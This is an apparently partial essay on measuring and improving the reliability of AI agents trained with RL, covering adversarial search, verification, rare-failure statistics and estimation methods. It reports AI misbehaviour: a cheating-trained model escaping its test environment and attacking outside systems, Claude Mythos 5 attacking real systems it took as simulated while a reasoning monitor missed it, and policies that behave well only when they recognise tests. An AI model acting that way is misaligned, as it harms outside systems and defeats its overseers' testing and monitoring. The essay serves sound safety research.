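Anthropic could not find a single root cause. Biased reasoning appeared in its RL transcripts but didn't become more common as training went on. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives stronger evidence that habits from RL carry over to new situations. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that it could pass by cheating. In simulated exercises, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems, while Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree.

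Good behavior can carry over to new inputs in the same way. When Anthropic added training tasks designed to improve the model's conduct, biased reasoning became less common on a test not used in training.

A developer who relies on RL alone would have to depend on this kind of carry-over. Anthropic also has monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen, and these monitors reliably caught these behaviours in its tests. Another type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated.

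### Can RL do the searching itself?

A defender of RL alone can reply that training should include the search for failures. Generated tasks, trained attackers and self-play against varied opponents all change what the policy practises on, so they count as RL alone. Gigaflow's simulated roads, for example, included reckless and half-blind drivers. If a second policy is rewarded for finding hazards, people don't have to foresee each one.

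Rohin Shah doubts that this can provide assurance. A developer would have to find every way the agent could fail catastrophically, because the agent might stumble on any that remained. Shah thinks an attacker with enough information about the agent might find them all, but it seems very hard to him to know that it has.

Christiano made a similar point with a hypothetical example in which finding the $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds. A developer who searches for a year would find about 24 failures. A million copies of the agent used for a year would together run for a million times as long, which is enough to encounter about 20 more. Even if deliberate search were 1,000 times as efficient as ordinary use, the copies would encounter about ten failures that the developer had missed.

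The arms race in Go supports Shah. After nine rounds, KataGo won nearly all its games against the attackers it had trained against, but a new attacker, with no access to the earlier rounds, then beat it in four games out of five. A developer who had seen only the first result might reasonably have declared KataGo safe. All the attackers in the arms race had used rings, so KataGo had trained against less varied attacks than one might expect from nine rounds.

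That is evidence against only one way of searching. Tseng and colleagues list methods they did not try, such as training against a whole population of strategies or aiming directly for a strategy that no opponent can exploit. DeepNash, which takes the second approach, has mastered Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and vastly more possible courses of play than Go. Office work has no fixed rules or short list of legal moves, so a search there has much more to cover.

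Shah's objection also leaves open the possibility that RL can make an agent reliable enough without anyone being able to show it. He has suggested that researchers might spend years failing to establish robustness, while the systems they train never fail catastrophically in practice.

### Proof and inspection

Verification aims to replace the search with a mathematical proof that no input makes the system misbehave. It works best for narrow properties. FAR.AI's essay describes a then-leading method for image classifiers that could guarantee a correct label for 77.8% of images after any sufficiently tiny change to the pixels. When the allowed change was three times as large, though still invisible to people, the figure fell to 54.6%.

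An agent poses two further problems: its network is far too complex for current proof methods, and nobody can write down precisely what counts as a catastrophe. Christiano suggests using a slow, trusted model of the overseer as the definition. A proof could then transfer the slow model's reliability to a fast one, and the slow model would be needed only during training. Shah replies that this may work in theory but would take a great deal of computation, because most verification methods need to evaluate the definition an enormous number of times.

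Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, might reveal a failure before any input triggers it. Christiano hopes it can do this for models that apply their intelligence to doing harm, which he distinguishes from models that blunder. Training makes a part of the network capable only if that part does something during training, so the abilities behind deliberate harm must be active on ordinary training inputs, where researchers can look for them. Blunders need not involve any such activity, so inspection would help much less with failures like KataGo's misjudgment of rings.

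Developers could train against whatever they find inside the network, but Christiano warns that doing so repeatedly might remove only the failures people can understand. If inspection reveals a potential catastrophe, he would treat it as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

Tools for examining a model's internal activity are still weak for this purpose. When Anthropic used them on Mythos 5, it found only weak evidence that some of the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state or expressed more confidence than that state indicated.

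## How can a very low failure rate be measured?

A developer who can't find every failure, or prove that none remain, can still try to measure how often a policy fails. The most direct way is to run it on many tasks and count. If the failure rate per task is ε and the tasks are independent, all N of them succeed with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. The highest failure rate that would still give a clean result 5% of the time is

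$$1-0.05^{1/N}\approx\frac{3}{N}.$$

Statisticians call this the 95% upper limit after N trials without a failure.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 0.33% | 900 |
| 0.1% (three nines) | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 (five nines) | 300,000 |
| 1 in 36.5 billion | 110 billion |

The last row is the imaginary agent's limit for losing all the company's records. Testing that limit at a million actions a day would take 300 years.

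To be likely to pass such a test, a policy has to fail much less often than the target rate. A policy that fails once in 100,000 tasks has only a 5% chance of completing 300,000 without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it would have to fail no more than about once in 2.8 million tasks. The test is still useful if the policy fails once, but the number of trials needed rises from 300,000 to about 470,000.

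### Why testing alone can't establish extreme reliability

Ricky Butler and George Finelli considered targets like aviation's $10^{-9}$ failures per hour in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). By the formula above, demonstrating that rate takes about 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, or 340,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need more than three centuries.

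Butler and Finelli also rejected the shortcut of testing several redundant programs separately and multiplying their failure rates. Multiplying is valid only if the programs fail independently, and to confirm that, engineers would have to measure how often the programs fail together, which is as hard as measuring the reliability of the whole system.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) by considering how much confidence a record without failures justifies. Someone who starts with no opinion about a system's failure rate and sees it run for a year without failing should give it only about even odds of running another year without failing. Much greater confidence has to come from something other than the test, such as knowledge of how the system works.

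Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were at least that safe, a company would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. To measure the death rate to within 20%, the company would need 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet.

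Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles are close to the smaller figure. But Waymo has changed its software during those miles, so they don't all test the same system.

RL raises the same problem, because every round of training produces a new policy. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* compares Li and colleagues' office agent before and after RL, task by task. The measured success rate rose on 291 tasks but fell on 126. Some of those drops are probably due to chance, since each rate comes from a limited number of attempts. Still, a developer can't use the old policy's failure-free record as evidence that the retrained policy is reliable without an argument that training introduced no new failures.

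Independent safeguards make testing far easier. With a permission system and a reviewer that each miss one attempted deletion in 1,000, the imaginary agent can attempt a mass deletion as often as once in 36,500 actions and still meet the target. Testing each safeguard on 3,000 attempted deletions and the agent on 110,000 actions would roughly support all three figures. Butler and Finelli's objection still applies, because the developer has to justify independence by argument. A developer who relies on RL alone doesn't have to make that argument but needs the 110 billion trials.

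### Repeated attempts are not new tasks

The 3/N rule assumes that trials are independent. Agent tests often run the same tasks many times, and repeat attempts give much less information than new tasks would.

Suppose a policy passes all 20 attempts on each of the 507 office tasks. If its failures are systematic, the other 19 attempts at each task only repeat the first result, so the test contains 507 independent trials and the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.59%. That is 20 times higher than the 0.03% limit that 10,140 independent attempts would give.

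*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* gives a general formula. If testers draw M tasks at random and attempt each one N times, the variance of the average success rate is

$$\text{Var}(\bar p)=\frac{1}{M}\left(\tau^2+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\rho(1-\rho)]}{N}\right),$$

where $\rho$ is the policy's true success rate on a task and $\tau^2$ is the variance of $\rho$ across tasks. More attempts shrink only the second term. More tasks shrink both.

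In a simulated example with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, the average success rate was 48%. Treating all 400 attempts as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, but the correct figure was 7.3. Even unlimited attempts at the same 20 tasks would leave a standard error of about 6.5 points. Extra attempts also can't correct for a poor choice of tasks.

To measure high reliability, testers should spend most of their budget on new tasks. Repeating a task is useful after a failure, to find out whether the failure is random or systematic.

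### Extrapolating from the riskiest inputs

Some methods estimate the rate of failures too rare to appear in a test by measuring how close a policy comes to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with a sample of the queries that a model will receive in use and measure the probability $p$ that the model produces a specified bad output for each one. A test that draws one output per query would record nearly all of them as safe, but $p$ distinguishes a query with a one-in-1,000 chance of producing that output from one with a one-in-a-billion chance.

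They convert each probability into a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$, and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

$$\log S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b.$$

Here $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries that score above $\psi$. Extending the line gives the score that one query in 100,000, or one in a million, should exceed.

To illustrate the line with invented numbers, suppose one query in 100 has at least a $10^{-6}$ chance of causing the bad output, and one in 1,000 has at least a $10^{-4}$ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third for each tenfold increase in the number of queries, the riskiest query in 10,000 should have about a 0.2% chance, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%.

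Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

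They also found that the total risk could be high even when no single query was very dangerous. If each of a million queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a bad output, at least one bad output is almost certain.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. A real failure can take many forms, so to estimate its probability a developer has to sample responses to each query repeatedly, and for an agent each sample may be a long rollout. The forecast also depends on only ten scores and assumes the test queries come from the same distribution as the queries in deployment.

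### When the forecast is too low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found a case where the forecast failed consistently. They took real user prompts that a dataset had marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters.

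Their analysis splits the forecast's error into three main parts:

$$\text{forecast}-\text{worst score in use}\approx T+C-G.$$

$T$ is noise from which inputs the test happened to include. It has the same distribution for every model, apart from its scale, and usually makes the forecast slightly too high. $C$ comes from curvature, and makes the forecast too low if the highest scores rise faster than a straight line. $G$ appears when real use includes a rare, dangerous kind of input that the test happened to miss. The test scores then come only from ordinary inputs, so no method of fitting the line can reveal the dangerous ones.

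Since $C$ and $G$ depend on the model, Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to make them smaller. They repeatedly split a large set of training tasks into a small "test" and a large "deployment", forecast the deployment's worst scores from the test, and adjust the model's weights to reduce the forecast's error. This changes only the training objective, so the method is compatible with RL alone.

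A model could make its worst case easier to forecast by becoming uniformly dangerous. In one variant, the forecast improved while the highest probability of the failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. To prevent this, the main method uses a score to update the model only when doing so would lower that score.

They tried it in two settings. In a password game, a language model had to keep a secret from users who tried to extract it, and 0.32% of prompts were attacks optimised against the model. In a grid world, an RL agent had to reach a goal while avoiding traps, and about 0.15% of layouts contained many traps. Small tests usually missed these rare cases. The table shows how many times smaller the squared forecast error became on new tasks:

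| Training | Password game | Grid world |
|---|---|---|
| Directly reducing risk or raising reward | Less than 6 | 15 |
| Training for an accurate forecast | About 60 | 14 |
| The same, with a correction to the forecast afterwards | About 75 | 52 |

These figures are for squared errors, so a factor of 60 means typical errors became about eight times smaller. In the grid world, ordinary RL improved the forecast as much as the new method did, and the new method did better only after the correction (52 against 26). So ordinary RL can also make rare failures easier to predict, at least when training includes enough of them.

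On the toxic prompts, an earlier attempt at the training ruined the model's replies. A gentler version cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

The method's training requires scores on a deployment-sized set of tasks, so it is most useful for a developer who will later need many forecasts from small tests. Training could also lower the score without making the model safer. The password score covered only the first token of the reply, so a model could have learned to leak the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies for such leaks. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them, and the trained model in none.

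### Making failures common and correcting for it

Importance sampling estimates a rare event by drawing samples from a different distribution in which the event is common. The more likely the change made a particular failure, the less that failure counts in the estimate:

$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\,\Phi(y_i).$$

Here $p$ is the probability of sample $y_i$ under the real conditions, $q$ is its probability under the altered ones, and $\Phi$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

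Suppose an altered policy fails in 10% of rollouts, and each failing rollout is ten million times as likely as under the original policy. The original failure rate is then one in 100 million. In this ideal case, 128 rollouts of the altered policy would be enough to estimate that rate with a standard error of about 27% of its value. Sampling the original policy directly would take about 1.4 billion rollouts for the same precision.

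In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared methods for estimating very low probabilities, using models with one, two and four layers. Each method estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top prediction for the next token after a random string of text. The true probabilities, which they found by running 4.3 billion strings, were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times. Importance sampling, which drew more heavily on strings likely to trigger the token, did best in these tests.

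If the search finds no string that triggers the token, however, the estimate is zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that this often happens with the rarest events. Its alternative method works in stages, each of which keeps the samples closest to triggering the token and generates new ones near them. If a tenth of the samples pass each of nine stages, the estimate is $0.1^9$, or one in a billion. The method works on the model's internal activity instead of its text, so it also depends on a statistical approximation of that activity.

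The best method depends on whether it is worse to overestimate or underestimate the failure rate. When Parulekar and Liu penalised both errors about equally, their method beat the strongest alternative on two of three models and nearly tied on the third. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, an alternative that tended to overestimate could do better. A developer deciding whether an agent might wipe a database should probably prefer to overestimate the risk.

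Other researchers keep the prompt fixed and estimate how often random sampling produces a bad output. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does this with a copy of the model with its internal activity steered towards unsafe behaviour. For some prompts, the original model produced a harmful output only after 10,000 or more samples.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) alters the model's weights instead. The method trains a copy of the model to raise a signal that makes the failure more likely, such as the probability of issuing a delete command, and penalizes the copy for concentrating on a few unnatural ways to fail. The developer then samples from the copy and applies the correction above. The method can start without any examples of the failure.

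They tested the method on more than 300 events, using models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For one family of events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the compute used to train the copy. For events rarer than one in 10 million on the smaller model, 95% of estimates made with 128 samples each fell within about a factor of 16 of the true probability, on average.

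The estimate can be far too low if the altered copy never finds one kind of failure. Suppose an agent can wipe a database by running a delete command or by restoring an empty backup, and it makes the second mistake 100 times as often. If the copy learns only to run delete commands, its samples may agree closely with one another and still give a rate about 100 times too low. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the samples provide no guarantee about failures that never appeared in them.

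These methods also measure different kinds of failure. Wu and Hilton measure systematic failures, because they vary the input and always take the model's top choice, while Yang and colleagues measure random failures by fixing the input and varying the output. An agent's total failure rate includes both kinds.

### Estimating the rate from inside the network

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano founded, wants to estimate the probability of a catastrophe without finding any input that causes one. It hopes to do this by analysing the network's internal structure.

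Wu and Hilton give an example in which it is clearly possible to estimate how often a model produces an output without finding an input that causes it. Suppose a model turns its input into a cryptographic hash, a string that looks random. Finding an input that produces a particular hash would take an impossible amount of computing, but estimating how often that hash appears is easy because every hash is about equally likely.

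Their paper also tests a simple version of the idea. This version splits the model's internal activity on each input into two parts, treats the parts as independent, and recombines them in every possible pairing, which turns 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The method beat ordinary sampling but not importance sampling. According to Parulekar and Liu, the parts aren't independent, and assuming they are tends to make rare events look more common than they are.

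Assuming independence can also be dangerously optimistic. The Alignment Research Center describes a hypothetical catastrophe that requires 20 internal features to be active at once, each with a probability of one in 100. If the features are independent, the catastrophe has a probability of $10^{-40}$. But if one unusual kind of document activates all 20, the probability could be as high as one in 100.

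ARC has since turned to simpler networks. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk about this work, the team now conjectures that an algorithm using a network's structure can estimate anything at least as well as random sampling can. The algorithm would need an explanation of the network. ARC's *Competing with sampling* says this explanation may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, since only the algorithm has to be able to use it.

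In May 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reported its first clear success in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a basic type of neural network. ARC's algorithm estimates an MLP's average output by tracking an approximate distribution of activity from layer to layer, without running the network on any input. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth as many arithmetic operations.

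The advantage was even greater for rare events. Given the compute needed for N sampling runs, the algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N with an error below 30%. In this range, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports that ordinary sampling was less accurate than always guessing zero. Sampling usually gives zero too, and when a sample does include an event, the estimate is far too high.

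All of these networks had random weights, and the algorithm relies on that randomness. Training creates structure that the algorithm doesn't track, so it can't yet estimate the failure rate of any RL policy. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is working on extending it to trained networks and expects this step to be much harder. If the extension works, ARC plans to train a model until its estimated rate of catastrophe is acceptably low (*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*). The estimate would give RL a training signal even if no rollout contained the catastrophe.

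### When use differs from the test

Every one of these methods estimates a failure rate for a particular distribution of inputs. If no input is more than K times as common in use as in the test, then

$$\varepsilon_{\text{use}}\leq K\,\varepsilon_{\text{test}}.$$

A developer who thinks some inputs could be 1,000 times as common in use as in the test therefore needs a measured failure rate of one-thousandth of the target. If use includes an input that could not have appeared in the test, K is infinite and the measured rate sets no limit on the failure rate in use.

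Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution so broad that every possible input has some small probability. This keeps K finite but may make it enormous. If K is a billion, showing that a policy fails no more than once in 100,000 tasks requires estimating a failure probability of $10^{-14}$. Ordinary sampling can't estimate probabilities anywhere near that small, which is one reason for wanting methods that can.

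Small shifts in the input distribution can matter too. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by common measures and still have arbitrarily different worst cases if the deployment is large enough. In the password game, drawing the test prompts only from the mildest family raised the squared forecast error from 3.08 to 13.83. Training for an accurate forecast worked almost as well under this shift as without it, but only because the researchers had samples of the harsher prompts.

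Jones and colleagues suggest collecting test queries from past use or a small trial release, then updating the forecast as new queries arrive. Updating would help when the inputs change gradually, but an attacker who adapts to the model can still change them faster than the forecast can be updated.

A policy that recognises tests creates a more serious problem. Suppose it fails once in 100 tasks that it treats as real, never fails when it recognises a test, and treats one test in 10,000 as real. Its failure rate in tests will be one in a million. More tests of the same kind will measure that rate more precisely, but they won't show how often the policy fails in real use.

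Importance sampling doesn't fix this by itself. It can correctly show that the policy almost never fails on a prompt that looks like a test, but that is little evidence of how the policy behaves on prompts that look real. Extrapolation has the same weakness, because the risk scores also come from tests.

ARC argues that a good enough estimator could still expose such a policy. A catastrophe usually requires a complicated series of actions, so a harmless policy should almost never cause one by accident. A policy that would cause one deliberately will occasionally mistake a test for real use, so its rate of catastrophe will be much higher even in tests. Even a rough estimate could reveal the difference. But this argument doesn't apply to ordinary mistakes, which make up most of an agent's failures.

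How well current models recognise tests is open to dispute. In a November 2026 post in LessWrong.ru's *Новости LessWrong.com* (2026), someone who builds alignment tests full time argues that frontier models are not very aware of being tested. A policy can also behave worse in real use because it mistakes that use for a test, as when Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems while treating them as simulated.

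### The experiment the question needs

For a given kind of task, researchers could answer Christiano's question by measuring how the failure rate falls with RL compute, then comparing the result with voting at the same total cost. One way to do it would be:

1. Choose tasks that a program can generate in unlimited numbers and score exactly, such as arithmetic or edits to a simulated database. The scorer must make errors much less often than the best policy.
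2. Start with a policy that already succeeds about 99% of the time. Continue RL, saving a copy whenever the total training compute has tripled, and repeat the whole run several times.
3. Test each copy on new tasks until it has failed 100 times, which gives the failure rate to within about 20%. At one failure in 100,000, this takes about 10 million tasks.
4. Rerun the failed tasks many times to separate random failures from systematic ones.
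5. Give other copies of the same starting policy less training, and spend the compute saved on voting.

Total cost depends on how much people use the system:

$$\text{total cost}=T+U\,k\,c,$$

where $T$ is the cost of training, $U$ is the number of uses, $k$ is the number of copies that vote and $c$ is the cost of one call. Suppose the policy fails 1% of the time after training that cost as much as 10 million calls. Three independent copies would cut the failure rate by a factor of 34. If failures fall in proportion to $1/C$, where $C$ is training compute, RL would need 34 times as much training to match that. The extra training costs as much as 330 million calls, while voting adds two calls per use. Voting would be cheaper for the first 165 million uses and RL after that. The imaginary agent would reach that point in 165 days, but a small company's agent might never reach it.

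Researchers should also plant hazards in the experiment at known rates, such as one task in 10,000. Leaving some types of hazard out of training would show whether reliability carries over to new hazards. Researchers could also test the estimation methods fairly by forecasting each failure rate from 1,000 tasks and comparing the forecast with the rate measured on the 10 million.

Much of this already exists in separate pieces:

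| Part of the experiment | Closest existing work | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Performance against RL compute | Khatri and colleagues' runs of up to 100,000 GPU-hours | Low failure rates, since the fitted curve levels off at 35.5% |
| Very rare failures after RL | Cusumano-Towner and colleagues' simulated driving | A comparison with voting |
| Very rare failures with voting | Meyerson and colleagues' million-step puzzle | RL training on the same task |
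| RL and voting with the same model | Wilson and colleagues' mathematics experiments | Equal total cost, and success rates near 100% |
| Estimates of rare failures | Yang and colleagues' events as rare as one in a billion | A series of policies with increasing amounts of RL |

None of these studies measures the part of the curve between 99% and 99.999% reliability and compares it with voting at equal compute. Doing so looks feasible with a small model and short tasks. Testing ten saved copies of the model on 10 million tasks each would take 100 million rollouts. Wu and Hilton used 4.3 billion model runs to establish their true probabilities, though each of those runs produced only one token.

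The shape of the curve would matter more than any single point on it. If the failure rate kept falling in proportion to $1/C$ down to one in 100,000, a developer with a heavily used system would have good reason to pay for more RL instead of more copies. If the curve levelled off and the remaining failures were random, having several copies vote would be worth the cost. If the remaining failures were systematic, neither more copies nor more training against the same overseer would help much, and the developer would need better training tasks, a different overseer or an independent safeguard.
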